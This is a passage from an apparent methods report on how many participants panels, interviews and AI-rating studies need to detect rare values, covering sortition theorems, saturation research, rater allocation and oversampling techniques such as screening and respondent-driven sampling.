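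### Theorems about how well a panel matches the public

Computer scientists have also asked how large a panel should be, and their answers can look like an alternative to the detection formula. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) examines when a decision that suits a panel drawn completely at random from the whole population will also suit everyone else.

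Brustle and colleagues start by measuring how far a panel is from the population on some feature, such as support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 1. If the population's scores are a pile of earth spread along the scale, and the panel's scores are another pile of the same total size, the *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the share of earth moved times how far it travels. Moving everyone by 0.05 gives a distance of 0.05, and so does moving 5% of people from one end of the scale to the other. They call a panel ε-representative of a feature if this distance is at most ε.

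Their central theorem concerns ℓ features at once and allows a probability δ of failure. A random panel is ε-representative of all the features with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is of the order of

(1/ε)² × (log ℓ + log(1/δ))

"Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier, so organisers cannot calculate an exact panel size from it. It does show that halving the permitted distance requires four times as many people, while adding features increases the number very little. The formula does not include the population's size, so a town and a continent would need panels of the same size.

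Brustle and colleagues first prove that the average distance falls below ε/2 once the panel has on the order of (1/ε)² members. They then show that a panel's distance is very unlikely to be far above average, since the chance of exceeding the average by t is at most e^(−t²k/4), where k is the panel's size. Finally, they add up the chances of failure for all ℓ features, the same argument that gave 688 participants for 50 overlapping values.

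This theorem leads to results about decisions. For example, a panel might divide a budget among m projects in the way that best suits its own members. If each person's cost lies between 0 and 1, a panel size on the order of (1/ε)² × m × log(1/ε) keeps the expected average cost to the population within ε of the lowest possible.

### Why a panel can match the public and miss the value

Holding a value is a feature scored 1 for holders and 0 for everyone else. The Wasserstein distance between the panel and the population is then the difference between their shares of holders. If 1% of the population holds the value, a panel with no holders is at a distance of 0.01, so it counts as ε-representative for any ε of 0.01 or more. A panel designer would normally accept a much larger distance.

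| Holders on a panel of 100 | Distance from the population | Can anyone express the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.19 | Yes |

By this measure, a panel with no holders of the value is exactly as representative as a panel with two. The panel with 20 reserved seats is almost certain to hear from a holder, yet it scores far worse than the panel with no holders. Measuring more features doesn't help, because a panel could lack holders of all 50 rare values and still be only 0.01 away on each.

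Organisers could insist on a distance below 0.01, which would ensure that the panel includes at least one holder, but this takes far more participants than finding one requires. For a two-score feature, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far a sample's average is likely to stray from the population's) guarantees a distance below 0.01 with 95% probability once the panel has 18,445 members. The detection formula requires only 299, because hearing from one holder doesn't depend on accurately estimating how many there are.

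The results about budgets have the same limitation. Suppose a budget closes a service that 1% of residents cannot do without and nobody else uses. If those residents bear the maximum loss of 1, the average loss rises by only 0.01, so a panel could choose this budget and still be within a small ε of the best average. The theorem is correct, but a near-optimal average does not rule out a serious loss to a few people.

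In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters prove a related result for a panel choosing one of m alternatives. People and alternatives are points in a space, and each person prefers closer alternatives. A random panel whose size is of the order of (1/ε)² × ln(m/ε) picks an alternative whose expected total distance from the whole population is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. Again, the required size doesn't depend on the size of the population, and it grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI alignment, where the sample consists of people's judgments on particular questions. It shows that with a large enough sample, the measured benefit of any candidate set of decisions is close to its benefit for the population. More flexible sets of candidates require larger samples.

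Both results apply to a fixed list of options, so a panel can choose almost perfectly from the list and still miss an option that would have been better for everyone. People with uncommon experiences may be most useful for suggesting a missing option, such as letting prisoners correct their own files. Flanigan and Volić point out that participants in a deliberation, unlike ordinary voters, create and refine the options as they go.

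Other research gives small groups a stronger claim to a seat. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) adapts the core, an idea from collective choice theory. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) states the principle that if a panel of k members represents n people, any group of at least q × n/k people is entitled to up to q representatives. On a panel of 100, 1% of the population would be entitled to one seat, instead of having a 63% chance of one. However, selection methods based on this principle need to know which people are similar. As with quotas, people who share a value but differ in every recorded characteristic would still depend on chance for a seat.

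## Choosing how much to ask each participant and when to stop

The detection formula includes a disclosure rate, which organisers can partly control by how much they ask each person. Someone with ten minutes and three lines to fill in will probably mention whatever comes to mind first. The same person might raise a rarer concern after an hour of conversation. Since time and money are limited, organisers must choose between hearing more people and hearing more from each of them.

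Interview researchers seldom calculate the number of participants in advance. They usually aim for *saturation*, the point at which new participants add few or no new ideas. This works fairly well for common ideas but poorly for rare values, because a few interviews in a row will nearly always miss a value that only 1% of people hold.

### Where the advice of 12 to 20 interviews comes from

The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced saturation in 1967 as a rule for building theories. A researcher would seek out varied cases until new ones no longer changed the theory. Most researchers now use the word more loosely, and for a long time their advice on numbers was based on custom. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) found only seven sources that gave numbers, and five of those offered no evidence. One source suggested six to eight interviews for a homogeneous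 group and 12 to 20 for a varied one, another suggested at least 15, and another 30 to 60.

Guest and colleagues examined 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV in Ghana and Nigeria. Fieldworkers had recruited sex workers at six sites, such as a hotel and a brothel district. All the women answered the same questions, in the same order, about how they talked about sex and how accurately people report it to researchers. Analysts labelled each idea in the transcripts with a code. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, 80 of them by the sixth interview and 100 by the twelfth. The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five more.

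Later papers give similar numbers. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) reviewed 23 articles and put saturation at 9 to 17 interviews, mainly for fairly homogeneous groups and narrow questions. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, recommend nine interviews to hear the main themes and 24 to understand what people mean by them.

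Organisers looking for rare values are asking a broad question of a varied group. Even if every participant is completely open, interviews with 20 randomly chosen people have only an 18% chance of revealing a value that 1% of people hold. The chance reaches 95% only for values held by at least 14% of people.

### Why silence is weak evidence

In the Ghanaian study, the first 12 interviews contained 92% of the codes found across the 30 interviews, not 92% of the ideas in the population. By this measure, every study reaches 100% at its last interview. A value held by 1% of women like those interviewed would have had a 74% chance of being absent from all 30 interviews, in which case it would not have counted as missing.

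Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, distinguished two thresholds that researchers often confuse. *Near saturation* means that 90% of a study's codes have appeared, and *true saturation* means that all of them have. In five sets of online interviews about medicines with patients or doctors, near saturation came after 15 to 23 interviews, in line with the usual advice. True saturation came at interview 30 of 30, 47 of 48, 67 of 70, 33 of 35 and 32 of 35, so new codes were still appearing in the last few interviews of every set.

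Squire and colleagues conclude that near saturation may be enough, since most of the late codes in four of the five studies belonged to concepts the researchers already knew about. That is reasonable for research on how patients read a drug label. But between 44% and 64% of the late codes applied to just one interview, as a rare value would, so someone looking for rare values would lose the most interesting data by stopping at near saturation.

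Some researchers use a more explicit stopping rule, such as the one Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) propose in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. Researchers count the different themes in the first few interviews, then compare the number of new themes in later interviews with that initial count. Suppose the first four interviews contain 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, or 19% of the initial count. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). With a threshold of 5%, the researchers stop after the eighth interview.

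Guest and colleagues tested the rule by repeatedly resampling interviews from three existing studies and shuffling their order. In the most varied study, with 60 women from Kenya and South Africa, the rule typically placed saturation at eight or nine interviews, when only 62 to 64% of the study's codes had appeared. A stricter version, requiring three consecutive interviews with nothing new, placed it at 16 interviews, when 76% of the codes had appeared.

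Even the strict version is almost uninformative about a value held by 1% of people. Three random interviews have a 97% chance of including nobody who holds it. A run would have to last 299 interviews to have a 95% chance of including someone who does, the same number the detection formula gave before interviewing began. Organisers can still use saturation to judge when they have heard the common themes and can spend the remaining interview time on something else.

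Who takes part in the last few interviews also matters. In the 2006 study, two of the five codes added from the Nigerian interviews were needed for sex workers on a university campus, who did not usually describe themselves as sex workers. Of Squire and colleagues' five studies, one covered patients with two very different conditions. Analysts created 69% of the late codes in that study during the analysis, compared with 18 to 27% in the other four. If new interviews stop producing new ideas, the organisers may have exhausted only the ideas of one kind of participant, so they should interview another kind before they stop.

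### Short answers make saturation come sooner

Saturation can also come early because interviewers didn't ask participants for more. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, tested this with 28 sets of lists from 1,147 interviews. Each set came from 20 to 99 people who listed everything they could think of on one of 18 topics, such as fruits, scary things or things that mothers do. For each set, the researchers fitted a curve to the number of new items each person added. They defined saturation as the point where the next person would add, on average, less than one new item.

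They then cut every list to its first three answers and repeated the analysis. They also counted how many common items the first ten people had named. They called an item common if at least 20% of a group of 20 had mentioned it in their full lists.

| | Full lists | At most three answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of people to reach saturation | 75 | 16 |
| Range across the 28 sets | 15–194 | 4–134 |
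| Common items named by the first ten people | 95% | 53% |

Asking each participant for fewer answers made saturation come much sooner but produced much poorer lists. In face-to-face interviews about what mothers do, saturation took 161 people with full lists and 20 with three answers each. The first 20 people named 279 different things with full lists, but only 25 with three answers each. A researcher who had asked for only three answers would have reached saturation with those 20 people and missed more than 90% of what they could have said.

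The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because if exactly four of 20 people mention an item and the people are in random order, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the first ten will mention it. The comparison with 53% is more informative because the people and items are the same and only the number of answers differs.

A limit of three answers removes rare values more often than common ones because people tend to name common things first. Weller and colleagues give the example of birds, where robins appear on more lists than penguins and nearer the top. In earlier work by Brewer, reading people's answers back to them and asking for more increased the number of items by about 50%.

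The lists most similar to lists of values come from two class exercises in which people had five minutes to write down the characteristics of a good team leader.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 31 |
| Different characteristics named | 151 | 141 |
| Common characteristics (at least 20% of 20 people) | 4 | 8 |
| People to reach saturation, full lists | 78 | 102 |
| People to reach saturation, three answers each | 134 | 29 |

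People's lists of leadership qualities overlapped far less than their lists of fruit. Apples appeared on 97% of the fruit lists, but the most frequent leadership quality, being a good listener, appeared on only 33% of the lists in one group and 45% in the other. Most qualities appeared on few lists, so a summary of the common ones would have left out nearly everything people wrote.

The first group also breaks the general pattern, since limiting people to three answers made saturation come later. The saturation figures for full lists deserve little weight, because they are projections far beyond the number of people who took part, and the curve for the second group was not statistically significant. The counts of what people wrote are more reliable. When asked for full lists, the first ten people named 62 characteristics in one group and 59 in the other. That is about 50% more than the 41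 that the first 20 people in each group named when limited to three answers each.

### Paying for depth or for more people

The detection formula can help organisers decide how much to spend on each participant. For a 95% chance of detection, they need roughly 3/(pd) people, where p is prevalence and d is the disclosure rate. The total cost is that number multiplied by the cost per person. Since prevalence affects every design in the same way, the cheapest design is the one with the lowest cost per person relative to its disclosure rate.

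Suppose 1% of people hold a value. A short questionnaire costs €20 per person, including recruitment, and one in ten holders would mention the value in it. An hour-long interview costs €100 per person, and six in ten holders would mention it. The questionnaire would require 2,995 people and cost about €59,900, while the interviews would require 498 people and cost €49,800. Because interviews cost five times as much per person in this example, they are worth using only if they make holders at least five times as likely to mention the value.

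Organisers can estimate these rates in a small trial by giving both formats to people known to hold an uncommon value. Asking each participant more questions does not fully replace recruiting more participants. Once nearly every holder would mention the value, further questions can hardly raise the chance of detection, and ten thorough interviews will still miss a value held by 1% of people about 90% of the time.

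### What better-chosen participants would save

Interviewers can also do fewer interviews by choosing people who are likely to say something new. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, measured this reduction by simulating 1,100 populations, each with 5,000 sources of information, such as people or documents. Each population contained 1 to 101 ideas, and the average chance of observing an idea in a source ranged from 9% to 91%. Like pd, that chance depends on whether the source contains the idea and whether the researcher draws it out.

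The simulation then collected sources until every idea had appeared at least once. It did this in three ways:

- Under *random chance*, it drew sources at random and kept them all.
- Under *minimal information*, it also drew at random but kept a source only if it contained at least one new idea.
- Under *maximal information*, it always chose a source with the largest possible number of new ideas.

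Van Rijnsoever ran each method 500 times on each population and recorded how many sources were enough in 95% of the runs. With 101 ideas and an average chance below 10%, random selection generally needed more than 1,000 sources. Minimal information needed about 46, and maximal information about 20.

If all 101 ideas had been equally common, at 9% each, about 80 random sources would have been enough. The rest of the thousand or more sources were needed to find a few ideas much rarer than average. Average prevalence is therefore a poor basis for planning, because the number of people needed depends on the rarest value organisers want to hear.

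Van Rijnsoever's figure of 46 sources excludes people who refuse to take part and sources that the minimal-information method rejects because they contain nothing new. Rejecting a source brings the search no closer to the end, so the method has to examine about as many sources as random selection does, though it avoids fully interviewing most of them. In practice, this would mean contacting over 1,000 people to arrange 46 interviews.

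That can still be worthwhile if a screening call takes five minutes and an interview takes two hours. However, the call would have to reveal whether a person holds a value that nobody has mentioned yet, and such shallow questioning tends to miss these values. Organisers can more realistically ask about experiences, such as time in prison, and use the answers to guess who might have something new to say. Maximal information is even harder to achieve, because it requires knowing who holds which ideas before interviewing anyone.

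Efficient selection also makes errors harder to catch. Maximal information produced only one to three observations of each idea on average, so researchers have few others to check against if a participant was joking or the interviewer misheard.

### Whether a formula can count ideas

Researchers using Fugard and Potts's planning tool enter three numbers: the prevalence of the rarest theme they want to find, how many times they want to hear it, and the probability of success they want. To have an 80% chance of hearing a theme with 10% prevalence at least twice, they need 29 participants. For a theme with 1% prevalence, they need 299, which is also the number needed for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once.

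Several qualitative researchers objected to the whole idea. In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, Braun and Clarke argue that it treats themes as diamonds scattered in the sand. They see a theme as more like a cake, which analysts make from what participants say, using their own skill and judgment, so they think it has no prevalence before the analysis. They add that one mention does not make a theme, that relevance matters more than frequency, and that a large sample can leave too little time to understand what each person said. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, they also object to using saturation to fix the number of interviews.

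Emmel (2015), in *Themes, variables, and the limits to calculating sample size in qualitative research*, argues more narrowly that the tool works only when a theme can be treated as a variable that each participant either has or lacks. Braun and Clarke themselves accept that the tool may be useful in research where several coders look for predefined themes and check that they agree.

Unlike themes, values mostly meet Emmel's condition. A former prisoner can believe that nobody should make decisions about a person without showing them their file, and this belief exists whether or not an analyst hears it. If nobody with this belief takes part, even skilled interpretation won't reveal it. The formula gives the chance that someone with the value is present and speaks, which is a necessary first step. It doesn't help analysts interpret the result, and Fugard and Potts offer it only as a practical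 aid to use alongside other considerations.

Braun and Clarke's argument still applies when someone has to describe the value. The same remark could fairly be described as "people should see their file before a decision", which might have a prevalence of 1%, or as "institutions should be open", which might have a prevalence of 60%. These descriptions lead to very different sample sizes. Organisers should therefore decide how specific a value must be to count as separate before they calculate anything. Otherwise, they can make any sample look large enough by describing values more broadly.

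Weller and colleagues raise a different problem, that calculations like this one give sample sizes that are too small. According to the formula, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including an idea with 20% prevalence. But the first ten full lists contained all the common items in only 18 of their 28 sets (64%). The 89% is the chance of hearing one particular idea, whereas the 64% counts only sets where every common item appeared, and most sets had about two dozen. So the result does not refute the formula for a single value, but it is a good reason not to use the formula to promise that nothing will be missed.

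### More raters or more items

Developers who collect ratings of AI answers face a similar choice. If they can collect 10,000 ratings, they can use 10,000 items with one rater each or 100 items with 100 raters each. They commonly collect three to five ratings per item. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) traces this habit to research on training models, although developers also follow it when testing models.

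Recent studies of testing often favour more raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a large pool of raters and two AI models, one of which matched the raters slightly better, and checked how reliably a statistical test could identify the better model. Even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results.

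The best number of raters per conversation depends heavily on what the developer measures. Pandita and Homan summarise simulations based on DICES, a set of conversations that people rated for safety. When the test compared only the most popular rating of each conversation, the smallest sufficient total was 1,000 ratings, with one rater per conversation. When it compared the full spread of ratings, 500 were enough, with 80 raters per conversation. Measures that use disagreement work better with more raters per conversation because more of the disagreement can be observed.

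Those simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling whole raters from real datasets. For one measure of the average rating error on DICES, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. On a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the necessary budget rose from 500 to 1,000 ratings.

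Other evidence also supports spreading ratings over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict the labels of a larger panel, using three collections of conversations labelled for emotion. A second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only 32 to 38% as much as the first. When the aim was to cover the panel's views broadly, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer. This was true at all 15 budget levels tested, and the difference was statistically significant at 14. According to the paper, the finding may not hold for other kinds of data.

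None of these experiments looked for rare values, and a value held by 1% of raters would barely change most of their measures. Detecting a rare value depends more on the number of different people than on the number of ratings, but each person also has to see an item on which the value makes a difference. Suppose the value makes a difference on 2% of answer pairs, and people who hold it always rate those pairs accordingly. A developer buys 10,000 ratings and gives each rater a random selection of pairs.

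| Raters | Ratings per rater | Chance that a holder sees a relevant pair | Chance that the value affects any rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 250 | 99% | 33% |
| 200 | 50 | 64% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2% | 86% |

Increasing the number of raters from 40 to 1,000 makes a very large difference, but going on to 10,000 adds almost nothing and would probably cost much more in recruitment. A developer in this position should therefore collect about ten ratings per person.

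The developer must then decide how many people should rate each pair. If a different person supplies every rating, assigning five raters to each of 2,000 pairs gives an 86% chance that at least one person who holds the value sees a relevant pair. Assigning 100 raters to each of 100 pairs gives a 72% chance, partly because there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 pairs is relevant. Spreading the ratings over more pairs is therefore better when nobody knows which pairs bear on a value. If the developer already has a good idea of which pairs do, perhaps because former patients helped to write the questions, it makes more sense to assign hundreds of raters to those few pairs.

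If only one participant holds a value, their dissent will look the same in the data as a rater pressing the wrong button. A developer could spend part of the budget asking people who disagree with the majority to explain why in a sentence, but would then collect fewer ratings in total.

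## Oversampling groups likely to hold a rare value

Organisers rarely know who holds an uncommon value, but they can often guess which groups are more likely to hold it. For example, former prisoners are probably more likely than other people to believe that people should see their file before a decision. If organisers recruit more former prisoners than a random draw would supply, they can hear that belief with far fewer participants. But this usually makes estimates for the whole public less precise and leaves fewer places for people with other experiences.

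### One group, one value and 300 participants

Suppose 1% of a population hold a value. One group makes up 5% of the population, and 10% of its members hold the value. These holders are 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the population, or half of everyone who holds the value. The other half are in the remaining 95%, where about 0.53% of people hold it. For simplicity, assume that every holder who takes part expresses the value.

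If n₁ participants come from the group and n₂ from everyone else, and p₁ and p₂ are the prevalences in the two parts of the population, then

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂

A proportional sample of 300 has 15 people from the group and 285 others. The chance that none of the 15 holds the value is 0.9^15, or about 0.21, and the chance that none of the other 285 does is about 0.22. Multiplying these gives just under a 5% chance of missing the value, so the sample has about a 95% chance of detecting it.

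If organisers instead take 60 people from the group and 240 others, the detection probability rises to about 99.95%. If a 95% chance is enough, they need only 29 people from the group and nobody else, about a tenth of the number they would need from the general population.

### The price in precision

In the sample of 60 group members and 240 other people, the group makes up 20% of the sample but only 5% of the population. Analysts have to correct for this with weights when they calculate percentages for the whole public. Each of the 60 gets a weight of 15/60 = 0.25, because together they represent the 15 group members a proportional sample would have included. Each of the 240 gets a weight of 285/240 = 1.1875.

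Unequal weights reduce precision because the answers of the heavily weighted participants influence the result more, and so do their chance peculiarities. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple formula for this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 300² / (60 × 0.25² + 240 × 1.1875²) = 90,000 / 342.2, or about 263, so for general questions about the public, the 300 participants give about as much precision as 263 chosen with equal probability. The loss can be much larger. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe a country where one region has 80% of the people and the other has 20%. If a survey takes 1,000 people from each region, its 2,000 participants give an effective sample size of 1,471 for national averages.

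The next table compares four ways to divide 300 places. It covers three values that each have 1% prevalence overall but differ in who holds them.

| Places for the group / others | Chance of hearing the value in the example | Chance if the value is equally common everywhere | Chance if nobody in the group holds it | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 / 285 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 300 |
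| 60 / 240 | over 99.9% | 95% | 92% | 263 |
| 150 / 150 | over 99.9% | 95% | 80% | 166 |
| 300 / 0 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0% | – |

Raising the group's places from 15 to 60 lowers the chance of hearing a value that exists only outside the group by three percentage points, a fairly small loss. Giving the group half the places lowers that chance far more and barely improves detection of the value in the example, which was already almost certain with 60 places.

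Kish's formula assumes that answers have the same average and vary equally in both parts of the population. This is often close enough for general questions, but it is wrong for the value itself, since 10% of the group hold it and almost nobody else does. The sample of 60 and 240 gives a better estimate of its prevalence than the proportional sample, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.48 percentage points instead of 0.56.

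Zipf and Valliant (2025) give a more extreme case in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*. To estimate total spending, they drew 50 mental health organisations with probabilities proportional to their number of beds. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, which would make the sample equivalent to a simple random sample of only eight organisations. A formula that accounted for organisations with more beds spending more gave 0.71, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 70. So 263 is a reasonable figure for questions unrelated to the group, but organisers should not apply it to every question.

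### Why detection and estimation need different samples

The best way to detect a single value is to draw all participants from the group where it is most common. Each additional group member multiplies the chance of missing the value by 0.9, while each additional outsider multiplies it by about 0.995. One group member therefore reduces the chance of a miss as much as about 20 outsiders would, however many people have already taken part. Recruiting outsiders is better only if a group member costs more than about 20 times as much to recruit.

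In *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance*, Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues (2011) tested this principle on data from sheep farms in Devon after the British foot and mouth outbreak of 2001. They estimated the probability that each farm had an undetected infection, based on its animals and its distance from infected farms. To have a 95% chance of detecting any remaining infection, inspectors would have had to test 945 farms on average if they chose at random, but only 184 if they started with the riskiest farm and worked down the list. Handel and colleagues point out that the estimates only have to rank the farms correctly for this to work. But if the probabilities are wrong, inspectors will misjudge how likely they were to find an infection.

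Estimation also requires people from outside the group. Suppose researchers want to know what share of the value's holders would accept a certain compromise. Half the holders are outside the group and may think differently, so a sample drawn only from the group would leave them out. Kalton and Anderson (1986) show in *Sampling Rare Populations* that if interviews cost the same whether or not the person holds the value, the best sampling rate for each part of the population is proportional to the square root of the value's prevalence there.

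Kalton and Chen, in *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census*, use a short formula for how much this reduces the variance (the square of the standard error), compared with a proportional sample:

variance reduction = 1 − (Σ √(A × W))²

For each part of the population, A is its share of all holders and W is its share of the population. Σ means the sum over all parts. In the example, the group has A = 0.5 and W = 0.05, and everyone else has A = 0.5 and W = 0.95. The square roots of A × W are 0.158 and 0.689, which add up to 0.847. Squaring this gives 0.718, so the variance falls by about 28%.

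The best sampling rate for the group is √(0.10/0.0053), or about 4.4 times the rate for everyone else, which gives it 56 of 300 places. For detecting the value, the group should get all 300. (A sample of 300 would include only about seven holders, too few for a useful estimate of anything about them, but the group's share of the places would be the same in a sample of 10,000.)

Kalton and Anderson conclude that oversampling substantially improves estimates only if the rare characteristic is common in the oversampled group and the group contains a large share of the people who have it. If the group in the example contained only a fifth of the holders, the reduction in variance would shrink from 28% to 6%. For detection, however, a group that contains a small share of the holders is still the best place to look if the value is common enough there.

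The gain also shrinks when full interviews cost much more than finding out whom to interview. Kalton and Chen calculated that oversampling particular city blocks in a survey of Black Americans would reduce the variance by 44% if a full interview cost the same as a screening question, but by only 12% if it cost ten times as much. In a search for an unknown value, the two costs are usually closer to equal, because it takes a full interview to learn whether a person holds the value.

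### Spreading the sample when the values are unknown

Recruiting every participant from one group makes sense only if organisers already know which value they want to hear, because otherwise they don't know which group to choose. Suppose a population has 20 groups of equal size, and in each group 10% of members hold a value that nobody outside it holds. Taking all 300 participants from one group makes hearing its value almost certain but rules out hearing the other 19. Taking 15 from each group gives each value a 79% chance of being heard, so organisers would hear about 16 of the 20 on average. For a 95% chance of hearing all 20, they would need 57 people from each group, or 1,140 in total.

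Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, reach a similar conclusion about detecting a disease when it first arrives in a country. Focusing on high-risk areas makes surveillance more efficient, but an authority that wants to catch every arrival has to watch the whole population, because a disease can also enter where nobody expects it. They suggest setting priorities by multiplying the likelihood of an arrival in each area by the harm it would do there.

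Organisers can use the same reasoning for values. In a consultation about prisons, former prisoners deserve extra places partly because they are more likely to hold relevant values and partly because people in prison would suffer most if organisers missed one of those values.

### Screening, areas and combined lists

Oversampling is easy if a register shows who belongs to the group, because organisers can draw extra names from it. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) calls oversampling a major challenge when nobody can identify the members in advance. For example, no public register lists everyone who has been a refugee, cared for a dying parent or spent time in prison.

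The most direct solution is *screening*, which means contacting people at random and asking a short question to find out who belongs to the group. To find 29 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, organisers need answers from about 580 people on average. If only 4% of people answer, as with a typical assembly invitation, they need to send 14,500 letters. Screening can still save money. If a screening call costs €5 and an interview €100, finding and interviewing the 29 costs €5,800, compared with €29,900 for interviewing 299 people chosen at random.

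The main risk is that members of the group say they don't belong to it. Suppose a screening call reaches 1,000 people, including 50 former prisoners, and 12 of them deny having been in prison. The organisers lose almost a quarter of the group, even though only about 1% of the people who said no gave a false answer. Those who hide their past may also hold different values from those who talk about it. Kalton and Anderson recommend a loose definition of the group at the first stage, because a second conversation can remove people who don't belong but can't bring back people already turned away.

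Organisers can contact fewer people by screening where the group is concentrated. The National Academies' *Improving Health Research on Small Populations* (2018) describes a study of Cambodian refugees in Long Beach, California, where about 12% of households included someone eligible. A local expert walked the whole area and marked the homes that looked Cambodian, using signs such as shoes outside the door, Buddhist altars and Southeast Asian plants. The researchers approached all the marked homes and a quarter of the others. They found eligible people in 58% of the marked homes and 2% of the others. At those rates, finding 29 eligible households would require approaching 50 marked homes or 1,450 unmarked ones.

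Including some unmarked homes gave every eligible person a chance of selection, even those who lived in ways the expert did not recognise. But the method depends on signs visible from outside the home, and a long illness or a prison sentence usually leaves none.

Researchers can also combine several incomplete lists, such as those of a patient group, a hospital and a charity. People on more than one list have a higher chance of selection, which analysts have to correct for. If researchers select one person in ten from one list and one in four from another, someone on both has a chance of 0.1 + 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.325. It is simpler to rank the lists and count each person only on the first one where they appear. This requires matching names across lists, and misspelt names and old addresses cause errors.

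Lists of this kind leave out people who have no contact with the organisations that keep them. Researchers studying deaf people in Washington in the 1960s compiled the fullest list they could from schools, agencies and deaf informants, and contacted everyone on it. They also screened one household in 120 across the area to find deaf people the list had missed. At the National Academies workshop, the statistician Marc Elliott warned that combining a list with general screening saves money only if the list covers at least about a third of the group.

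### Networks and referrals

People often know others who have had an uncommon experience. In *network sampling*, researchers contact households at random and ask about a clearly defined set of other people, such as the residents' adult siblings, so one contact can cover several households. Someone with four siblings in different homes has more chances of selection than an only child, so analysts give that person a lower weight. Kalton and Anderson note that this method can reach people in institutions, whom a household survey would miss; a prisoner, for example, can enter the sample through a sister at home.

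The method works only if relatives know about the experience and are willing to mention it. It also raises an ethical problem, because researchers may learn from a brother that someone has cancer before that person has consented. Asking the brother to pass on an invitation would be safer, although some relatives would never deliver it.

In *snowball sampling*, researchers start with a few members of the group, ask them to name others, then ask those people to do the same. It is cheap and can reach groups for which no list exists, but people with many contacts are more likely to take part than isolated people. Isolation often shapes what people value. For example, a refugee who has no contact with others from the same country may care about things that well-connected members of a refugee association have never had to consider.

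*Respondent-driven sampling* is a more controlled version in which participants get a few coupons to pass on to people they know. Researchers record who recruited whom and how many group members each person knows, and use both to calculate weights. At the same workshop, Sunghee Lee of the University of Michigan described how unpredictable recruitment can be. In a study of people who inject drugs, 22 initial participants in Detroit led to a sample of 285, but ten in suburban Macomb had led to only 19 after three months. In a study of Korean immigrants, recruitment almost stopped within two weeks, and the researchers eventually needed 110 initial participants in Los Angeles to get 306 interviews. The participants were younger and more educated than Korean immigrants in census survey data.

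Estimates from these samples can also be much less precise than they look. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites a simulation based on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. *Our health counts*, a study of Inuit in Ottawa, assumed a ratio of two (a "design effect" of 2) when planning to recruit 500 adults. With that design effect, 500 recruits give the same precision as 250 people chosen at random, but with a design effect of 5 to 10, they give the precision of only 50 to 100. If the goal is to hear a value once, this loss of precision matters less than the chance that all the recruits come from the same few circles of friends.

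Researchers can also recruit where members of the group gather. For surveys of gay and bisexual men, American health researchers list bars, clubs and other venues, choose places and times at random, and approach every nth man who passes. Their list for Atlanta had 183 venues, but a later check using a dating app showed that it missed an important area around four historically Black colleges. Patrick Sullivan of Emory University told the National Academies workshop that recruiting 10,000 men through websites and apps costs about a hundredth as much as recruiting them at venues, although online studies have tended to reach too few Black and Hispanic men.

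### Booster samples and separate studies

Once organisers have found extra participants, they can add them to the main process or consult them separately. A *booster sample* adds members of a group to an existing survey and asks them the same questions as everyone else, so their answers are easy to compare. Smith (2019), in *Booster samples of marginal groups vs separate focussed studies*, assesses both options for British surveys that follow people over many years. Boosters make the weights more unequal and leave little room for questions specific to the group, because every added question lengthens the survey.

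For very small groups, Smith prefers separate studies, which let researchers choose a recruitment method that suits the group and ask questions that would make no sense to most people. But the results are hard to combine with those of the main survey, and a small study is easy to cancel when money is short. Smith recommends that these studies include a core set of the main survey's questions so that researchers can still compare the results.

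A separate study is usually better for finding values. The standard questions cover what their authors already considered important, so asking 60 former prisoners those questions mostly shows how former prisoners feel about other people's concerns. A booster sample is more useful afterwards, when organisers have identified a value and want to compare how common it is inside and outside the group.

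### Choosing the next participant from earlier answers

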